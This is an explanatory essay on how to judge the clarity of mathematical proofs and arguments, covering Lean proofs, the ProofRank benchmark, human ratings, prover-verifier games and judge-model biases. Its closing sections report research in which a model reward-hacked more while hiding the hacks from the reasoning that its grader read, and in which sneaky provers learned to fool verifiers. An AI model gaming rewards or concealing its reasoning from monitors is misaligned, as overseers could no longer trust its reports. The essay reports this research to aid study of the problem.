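- The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is ½. A zero on the left, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, would have a mirror image on the right, so the rest must all lie on the line.

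Another guide, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, draws each of the 175,187 files as a rectangle on a map and predicts the file's area of mathematics. The predictions are rough, since they agree with a language model's reading of the file only about half the time.

Rubinstein is writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. The second draft, dated two days after Alpöge's announcement, is 265 pages long. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. As a proof it is far weaker than the Lean code, but a mathematician can learn much more from reading it.

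On the day of the announcement, Terence Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The first is a result about the Euler equations for fluids, which has a proof that people can read. The second concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which also account for friction within the fluid. Its paper makes the general strategy clear but still needs proper writing. The Riemann hypothesis comes last because its proof existed only in Lean. All three results have Lean proofs, so ranking them by whether Lean accepts their proofs would have put them level.

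### Faults that show in the formal structure

Two badly written arguments often differ in their formulas as well as their wording, and a program can detect some of the faults. Each of these features can be a fault, but each can also help the reader:

| Feature | How a program can find it | When it may help the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Unused step | Tracing the answer back never reaches it | It is an example, or a warning about a tempting mistake |
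| Missing citation | The step fails with what it cites but passes with all the premises | The missing premise is obvious |
| Large step | It takes more than a set number of small inferences | The reader knows the shortcut |
| Very small steps | Several steps in a row could be one step within that limit | The reader is a beginner |
| Repetition | Two steps have the same formula | The first was many pages ago |

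The limit on step size is hard to choose. Getting from Alonzo's five premises to the answer takes about seven small inferences, and the largest step in the published proof takes three. A limit of three would accept that proof and reject a jump straight to the answer. But the number of inferences is only loosely related to difficulty. A reader may follow seven routine inferences easily and then spend an hour on one unexpected substitution.

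Before Sernau's versions of the Riemann proof appeared, volunteers tried to shrink the original by deleting everything that the final theorems do not use. Jay reports that this removed about 8% at most, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's compact edition is more than 99% shorter than the original, so nearly all the excess was in steps that the original proof used but a better proof could do without. Tracing the dependencies of one proof cannot reveal this excess, because it finds only the steps left unused by the existing argument.

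Whether a file counts as unused also depends on how the program defines use. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a commenter reported 204 files that were "not referenced anywhere", but every file except the main one is imported by another. The commenter may have meant files whose contents are never used, which can be true even of imported files.

### Assertions about the text itself

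An assertion can also be about the writing. For example, a program can check that every technical term has a definition before its first use:

```python
for term in technical_terms:
    assert defined_at[term] < first_used[term]
```

The numbers being compared are positions in the text, and preparing them takes judgement. A program can easily find the word "kernel", but someone or something has to decide whether it is a technical term and which sentence defines it.

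Similar assertions could require that every abbreviation be explained, that every symbol keep one meaning, or that every sentence have at most 40 words. The word limit would reject the 65-word version of the Alonzo proof and accept the other. This is consistent with the argument at the start, because the program now receives the text as well as the formulas.

But a text can pass all of these tests and still be obscure:

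> A person is flat if he feels empathy or has compassion. He is round if he provides care, tall if he loves wildlife, wide if he helps animals and deep if he harms them. Anyone flat is round. Alonzo has compassion, so he is flat and therefore round. He is also tall. Anyone round and tall is wide, so Alonzo is wide. He is either wide or deep, but not both, so he is not deep.

A text can define every term before using it, keep its sentences short and its steps small, include nothing unused, and still make the reader keep looking back to find out what the words mean. A further rule could forbid giving familiar words new meanings, but a writer could get around it with labels such as "type 1" and "type 2". The rule would also reject much good mathematics, which uses "group", "ring" and "field" in special senses without confusing anyone who knows the subject.

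The deeper problem is that clarity depends on the reader. "The zeros are symmetric about the line" is clear to a number theorist and may mean nothing to someone else, but a test that uses only the text gives the same result for both. The test can partly account for the reader, for instance by exempting a list of terms that second-year students know, but this covers only vocabulary, not whether a student will see why the proof begins where it does or what a lemma is for. An assertion about that would need a description of how the student thinks, and its verdict would be only as good as that description.

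A language model may still be able to judge clarity, because it reads the prose and so has access to everything that distinguishes the good version from the bad ones. But no fixed rules determine its verdict, so its judgement needs testing against readers.

### Clarity among other qualities

A good argument needs more than clarity and valid steps. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) combines ideas from logic, rhetoric and dialectic (the study of how people resolve disagreements through discussion) into a taxonomy with three main qualities. The last column of this table compares these qualities with what formal checks can do.

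| Quality | What it includes | What an executor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Logical cogency | The premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it | Whether the premises entail the conclusion, and whether it needs all of them |
| Rhetorical effectiveness | Clarity, arrangement, credibility, emotional appeal and an appropriate style | Simple assertions about the text |
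| Dialectical reasonableness | The audience accepts the arguments as worth considering, they help to resolve the issue, and they answer the objections one would expect | Which arguments survive a given list of attacks |

An entailment test covers only part of the first row. In the taxonomy, premises are sufficient if they make it rational to draw the conclusion, so the sample of 50 engineers may be sufficient without entailing anything about the next engineer. Conversely, a conclusion that repeats a premise is entailed but gains no support.

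Clarity and arrangement are parts of effectiveness, which is how well a text persuades its audience. A clear text uses correct and mostly unambiguous language and avoids needless complexity and digressions. A well-arranged text presents the issue, the arguments and the conclusion in the right order.

However, clarity can make an argument less persuasive. People objected to the Italian campaign slogans once their claims were explicit. Persuading readers is therefore poor evidence that a text is clear. A clear argument can also be wrong. "Alex lacks access, not being a manager" is clear, which makes its mistake easier to find.

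### What proofs are for

How much clarity matters depends on what people want from an argument. Mathematicians argued about this in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had begun to solve famous problems. In the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, put understanding first and call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for it.

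The proxy used to work well because solving a famous problem nearly always took new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that producing "true/false" statements ever faster will leave no time for this. They accept that AI could also improve understanding, depending on how people use it.

A small example shows the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing why. Timothy Gowers, a medallist who did not sign, recalls in Gowers (2026), *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he noticed a pattern in the differences between powers. For cubes it looks like this:

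| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

The final number is 3 × 2 × 1, and for nth powers it is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. One way to prove the result for cubes is to multiply out the brackets in this equation and see that everything cancels except 6:

(x + 3)³ − 3(x + 2)³ + 3(x + 1)³ − x³ = 6

This proof is complete, but it gives no reason for the 6. Another proof starts from the fact that (x + 1)ⁿ − xⁿ equals nxⁿ⁻¹ plus lower powers of x. Taking differences therefore multiplies the leading term by its exponent and lowers the exponent by one. The leading term goes from x³ to 3x², then to 6x, then to 6, and the lower powers disappear along the way. The 6 is therefore 3 × 2 × 1, and the same argument works for every n. A proof assistant would accept either proof of the result for cubes.

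Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Someone who relies on a theorem to design a cryptographic system needs it to be true, whether or not they can follow the proof. Hales also has long experience with a proof that was hard to check, his own proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Formalizing it took about 20 years' worth of human work.

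De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that a genuine proof must be both logical, so that a mechanical procedure can check it, and intelligible, so that it gives people ideas they can grasp and use. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. With AI, a proof can pass a mechanical check without being intelligible.

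An intelligible argument without a reliable proof causes trouble as well. De Toffoli and Duede cite a 1993 complaint that William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces contained a major insight but such incomplete proofs that it could block further progress. Readers can now find problems in a proof quickly. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

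In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind doubts the medallists' view that understanding deserves first place, calling it "in some sense, a luxury". He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, and thinks they can build on machine-made proofs in the same way. The other respondent, Levent Doğan, agrees with the medallists about understanding, but objects that universities and journals have rewarded results for decades.

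In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes that new and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn academic credit comparable to that for proving an open problem. Someone would then have to judge which explanations are compelling, which Lean could not do.

A formal check is most valuable when people seriously doubt the result. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) compare two cases. OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is "mostly incomprehensible", so the Lean version did much to convince people that the result is correct. The Lean version does not show that the written proof is correct, because the two do not correspond, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show in a paper that Torres summarises. Fermat's Last Theorem was not in serious doubt before Anthropic's 13-million-line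 formal proof, so that proof is valuable mainly for what mathematicians can do with it, and Avigad and colleagues expect it to have little lasting use.

They also describe a team that was formalizing a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions when a company's AI finished the job first. The team tried to clean up the AI's code, but found it easier to throw the code away and write a better version, still with help from AI.

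A reliable check can also make it easier to improve a proof's clarity. Sernau's team could rewrite almost all of the Riemann proof, and replace some of its arguments, because Lean could confirm that the new version still proved the same five theorems. Rewriting a long prose proof is riskier, since any change may introduce a mistake that nobody notices.

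## Attempts to measure clarity

Formulas alone cannot show how clear an argument is, so researchers have measured features of the text with programs, collected people's ratings, tested whether a weaker model can check the argument, and tested what readers notice or understand.

### Measurable stand-ins

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) presents ProofRank, a benchmark that measures five narrower properties of a proof instead of scoring its quality directly, because mathematicians disagree about what makes a proof good. The benchmark has 382 problems at the level of high-school competitions, each with a known final answer. Models must give a full written proof as well as the answer.

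ProofRank compares two models on a problem only if both solved it. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the final answer is right and that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. On a sample of 200 solutions, the judge was right 93.5% of the time. Most of its mistakes were accepting proofs that left out an important step.

The filter matters because wrong proofs often look simple. When Petrov and colleagues removed it, 18 of the 20 ratings for the five most accurate models fell, while most of the weaker models' ratings rose. Step-3.5-Flash, one of those weaker models, produced many short, high-level arguments that contained a mistake, and the judge preferred these to longer, correct proofs.

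| Measure | What it captures | How ProofRank measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | How little of the text is unnecessary | A model shortens the proof as far as it can, and a program compares the lengths |
| Computational ease | How well the proof avoids heavy calculation and long lists of cases | A judge model picks the better of two proofs |
| Cognitive simplicity | How easy the argument is to follow | A judge model picks the better of two proofs |
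| Diversity | How many different approaches a model uses in four attempts | A model groups the correct proofs by technique |
| Adaptivity | Whether a model can write a correct proof with a requested technique | A judge model checks that the proof really uses it |

Diversity and adaptivity describe a model rather than a proof. Cognitive simplicity is the closest of the five qualities to clarity, and conciseness covers one part of clarity.

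### Comparing two proofs for conciseness

ProofRank divides the number of words in a proof by the number in its shortest equivalent version, so it doesn't penalize a proof for being long when its approach needs more steps. A ratio of 2 means that half the words can be cut.

Suppose proof A has 600 words and the model can cut it to 300, while proof B has 400 words and the model can cut it to 160. Their ratios are 2 and 2.5. ProofRank takes the difference as a share of the larger ratio:

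(2.5 − 2) / 2.5 = 20%

This difference is above the 10% margin for ties, so A counts as more concise although it is 200 words longer. If the model could cut B only to 185 words, B's ratio would be about 2.16, the difference would be 7.5%, and the two proofs would tie.

A program turns the results of all these comparisons into ratings, much as chess federations do with games. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, A should win a comparison with probability

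1 / (1 + e^(−d/400))

This gives 65% for a gap of 242 points and 99% for a gap of 1,800.

### Results from ProofRank

Petrov and colleagues rated 13 models and two weak ones for reference. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. These are some of the results:

| Model | Problems solved | Average length ÷ shortest length | Conciseness rating | Computational ease rating | Cognitive simplicity rating |
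|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1.46 | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1.93 | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1.43 | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 3.51 | 165 | 1027 | 1169 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 2.64 | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 |
| Qwen3-8B (reference) | 8.1% | not given | 750 | 1209 | 1324 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. The model often restated the goal, defined each step in great detail and repeated the result before giving the final answer.

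Accuracy correlated strongly with only one of the five measures, adaptivity (rank correlation 0.89), which is unsurprising because an adaptive proof also has to be correct. Its correlations with the other four were between 0.2 and 0.4, which could be due to chance with only 13 models. Qwen3-8B solved few problems, but the judge rated its correct proofs almost as easy to follow as GPT-5.4's.

The models differed much less in cognitive simplicity than in conciseness. Among the 13 main models, the highest and lowest simplicity ratings were 242 points apart, so the top model's proof would lose to the bottom model's about a third of the time. Either the models' proofs are about equally easy to follow, or the judge cannot tell them apart very well.

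On most of these scales, neither end is better for every reader. An expert may want the shortest version, while a student may need the steps it leaves out. A low ratio also does not make a proof clear. If a writer removes every word the logic does not need, the ratio is 1, however hard the proof is to follow.

### Checking the measures against people

To validate these measures, three of the paper's authors and an outside annotator with experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad compared pairs of proofs. Petrov and colleagues scored agreement as 100% if two people gave the same verdict, 50% if only one of them had a preference, and 0% if they preferred different proofs. Guessing would score about 50%.

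| Quality | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and ProofRank's method |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |

The judge model thus agreed with people about simplicity as well as people agreed with each other. The samples were small, though. People compared only 62 pairs twice for each quality, and the outside annotator saw 22 of them.

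Annotators barely agreed about conciseness because proofs can be wordy in different places. One proof may explain routine algebra at length while another keeps restating its goal, and annotators differed on which was worse. ProofRank's ratio is computed by a fixed procedure, but it does not match their impressions much better than guessing. Raw length matched them less well, at 42.3%.

One pair of proofs shows how these qualities come apart. The problem is to place as many rooks as possible on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 cells so that no rook attacks four others. The longer proof has 653 words, and its main idea is short:

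1. A rook away from the border must be the first or last in its row or column, so the border cell beyond it in that direction is empty.
2. No two of these rooks can be the reason why the same border cell is empty.
3. There are therefore at most as many rooks as border cells, which is 8,096.

The other proof has 526 words and counts overlapping sets of rooks. Both annotators found the longer proof wordier but also more elegant, more insightful and conceptually simpler. A measure of clarity based on length would have ranked the two proofs in the wrong order.

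### Human ratings

People have mostly rated arguments outside mathematics one at a time, and they have often disagreed. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) uses scores from 1 to 3 that three experts had given online posts on clarity and 14 other qualities from the taxonomy of logic, rhetoric and dialectic. The experts' agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

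Asking a simpler question does not necessarily make annotators agree. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), ten people read each argument and answered yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech. The researchers chose annotators who had been reliable on earlier tasks, but average agreement was only 0.12. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) notes that the 2019 researchers attributed the low agreement to the subjectivity of the task.

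Agreement was much higher in *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), where two annotators reached 0.84 on the structure of school essays and 0.95 on their overall quality. The essays may have differed more obviously in quality than the online posts, and people who mark school essays may share clearer expectations. But high agreement between two similar markers is weak evidence of what other readers would think.

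Asking people to choose between two texts also seems to work better than asking them to score each one. Petrov and colleagues first had annotators rate proofs from 0 to 5, but the scores were too noisy to use. When annotators compared pairs of proofs instead, they agreed on simplicity 80.7% of the time, which would be roughly 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Whose clarity an average describes

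If raters disagree only because each judgement is a bit random, a larger panel solves the problem. Suppose two raters' scores have a correlation of r. The average scores from two separate panels of n raters then have a correlation of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.12, this gives 0.58 for panels of ten and 0.85 for panels of forty.

A larger panel does not help when raters disagree because they need different things. Imagine two proofs of one theorem, with these average scores out of 10:

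| Readers | Terse proof | Detailed proof |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 9 | 6 |
| Students | 2 | 8 |

If half the panel are experts, the detailed proof wins 7 to 5.5. If 80% are experts, the terse proof wins 7.6 to 6.4. Both results can be very precise, but they reflect the mix of people on the panel, and a student can't use either to decide which proof to read. Petrov and colleagues suggest running separate comparisons with school students, undergraduates, teachers, competition coaches and research mathematicians, and recording each person's background.

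Another solution is to name the reader in the instructions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a judge model a prompt for scoring a model's written reasoning, and tells it to assume that the reader is the person who asked the question. The judge gives two scores:

- **Legibility:** whether that person could follow the reasoning without help.
- **Coverage:** whether they could get to the final answer from the text without adding any reasoning of their own.

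The judge is prompted not to lower the legibility score for bad reasoning, so a confused argument can get full marks if the reader can see how it is confused. This separates clarity from correctness more cleanly than ProofRank does, because ProofRank excludes wrong proofs.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that AI developers publish a similar score from 0 to 4, assigned by a judge model that they have calibrated against human ratings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already report on whether people can read their models' reasoning, but they define legibility differently, so readers cannot compare their results.

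All of these ratings record a person's or a model's impression of clarity. People can feel they have followed a text and still miss what is wrong with it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating AI answers, found that fluent language and citations strongly shaped their judgements and could hide factual errors.

### Checkability by a weaker reader

Readers who have followed a text should be able to spot a mistake in it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea to train models to write more clearly. They call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check.

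The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. People judged solutions from before the training reliably, but were slower and less accurate with those from after it.

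The team then trained two models against each other. The "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" estimates whether each one is correct. In each round:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect ones that do.

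The prover's reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with other attempts at the same problem. This table applies the version that worked best to four made-up attempts:

| Verifier's score, compared with the average | Is the solution correct? | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Yes | +2 | −2 |
| +1 | No | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
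| −2 | No | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the helpful prover loses a point for a correct solution because the verifier failed to identify it as correct. This penalty creates the pressure to write clearly. The sneaky role stops the verifier from approving whatever looks tidy, because the verifier has to learn to reject tidy solutions that are wrong.

After several rounds of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they could before training. The prover had become much more accurate, but it was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to find, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

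The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two had equal computing power, the solutions were hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

The team was surprised that writing for a small model also helped people. This result is the main evidence that a weak model can stand in for a human reader, but it comes from grade-school problems and one kind of test. Being easy to check is also only part of being clear. Anyone can check the algebraic proof about differences of cubes without learning why the 6 appears.

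*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover's job between two models. One solves the problem and does not change during training. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The answers therefore stay as accurate as before, and the rewritten solutions looked clearer to the researchers, who have not yet measured the improvement with human readers. They also suspect that part of the original loss arose because the prover had no chance to think before writing its proof.

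### Tests of readers

Planting errors is another way to find out what readers notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. Unclear writing often leaves out explanations, so a test that plants only false statements would miss much of what makes a text hard to follow.

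*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a similar test of an AI checker on papers about AI. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, including 66.7% of those in mathematics and 55.9% of those in the text. With so few mistakes of each kind, the difference may be due to chance. Litvak did not count false alarms, but in *To Err Is Human*, researchers confirmed 83.2% of the 316 problems that the checker reported in a separate set of papers.

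These studies compare readers, or measure one reader, on a fixed set of texts. A test of clarity would instead compare texts, using similar readers. Researchers could plant the same mistake in two versions of an argument, give each version to a similar group of readers and see which group finds it more often. They would need to vary where the mistake is, because a version might draw attention to one step. They would also need about 350 readings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of readings that find the mistake, at the usual level of significance.

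Readers can also be tested on how an argument fits together. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered questions about which steps in AI reasoning depended on which others. The 50 multiple-choice questions covered 30 texts. People did poorly, and neither a scientific background nor familiarity with such texts helped. Those who spent longer on a question did no better.

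The texts may still have been clear. The correct answers depended on which steps actually influenced the model's later steps, and a model can write that one step follows from another without having used the earlier one. A reader could therefore understand the written argument fully and still get the question wrong.

A formal proof would be a better answer key for a test of clarity. In PROOF-R1's proof about Alonzo, for example, the step "he helps animals" cites the rule about people who love wildlife and provide care, and the step showing that Alonzo does both. A researcher could show people different wordings of the proof and ask what "he helps animals" relies on. The solver would confirm that the cited rule and step are enough to prove it, and the readers' answers would show which wording makes the connection easier to see.

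### Biases of judge models

Reader tests are slow and expensive, so most large evaluations use judge models, which have several known biases. A judge may favour the text that comes first, the longer text, or its own writing. Petrov and colleagues address order bias by randomising the order and including the bias in their rating formula. Without these steps, a judge that picks the first of two equally good proofs 60% of the time would give an advantage to any model whose proofs usually came first.

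A judge model's bias towards its own writing is harder to remove. ProofRank used GPT-OSS-120B both as the judge and as one of the models being rated. GPT-OSS-120B ranked its own proofs near the bottom for cognitive simplicity, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but another judge might have ranked them even lower.

Models are not always lenient with themselves when they check for correctness either. In the proof-checking test of *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about equally accurate on its own proofs (91%) and o3's (89%). But o3 judged only 81% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 92% of Gemini's. Both models are old, and the gap may partly reflect how hard each set of proofs was to judge.

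The form of the question also affects how often a judge agrees with people. Petrov and colleagues first had a judge score each proof from 0 to 10, using written criteria such as the level of mathematics required. It agreed with people about cognitive simplicity 66.1% of the time, and 85.3% of the time when it compared two proofs directly. But a judge comparing pairs can pick a winner when there isn't one. In one case, it chose between two proofs that both annotators called a tie.

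A judge's verdict, unlike a solver's, also doesn't follow from a fixed rule. When a judge gives a proof 3 out of 4 for legibility, its explanation is more text from the same model, and a different model or a slightly different prompt may give a 2. Calibration against human ratings shows how closely a judge's scores match those ratings on average for the kinds of text in the sample. A developer has to repeat the calibration after replacing the judge, or when the models being judged start to write in a new style.

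### When a score becomes a training target

These biases matter more if a developer trains a model to raise its score, because the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of writing more clearly. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. They counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. Such attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round of training when the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size. With a verifier ten times that size, they found no successful attack after the verifier's first version.

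When Petrov and colleagues strongly urged models to be brief, conciseness ratings rose by more than 1,000 points for the median model, but the share of problems solved fell by 10.9 percentage points, and by 31.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had started to skip necessary steps. ProofRank's filter detected these omissions, but a developer who rewarded brevity without such a filter would also reward incomplete proofs.

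Google has reported what happened when a penalty reached a model's written reasoning by accident. The model was learning to complete tasks, and the training penalised "reward hacking", which means using a shortcut to get a high score without doing the task properly. The grader could see the model's reasoning, so the model could also avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

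| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking far less often, when it was probably hacking more. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of them, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests the penalty caused the change. It was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

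A reward for clarity could do much the same kind of damage as the penalty for shortcuts. If a judge prefers reasoning without dead ends, doubts or awkward assumptions, a model could learn to leave these out of the text while they still affect its answer. The text would then be easier to follow but less informative. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* similarly warns that length penalties encourage models to compress their reasoning, which may make it less useful to anyone checking it.

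A developer can reduce this risk by training for clarity only in a separate explanation written after the reasoning, as the decoupled prover-verifier game does with its translator. The original reasoning then remains available for comparison. The developer can also keep some reader tests out of training and check whether the judge's scores rise without readers finding more of the planted mistakes.
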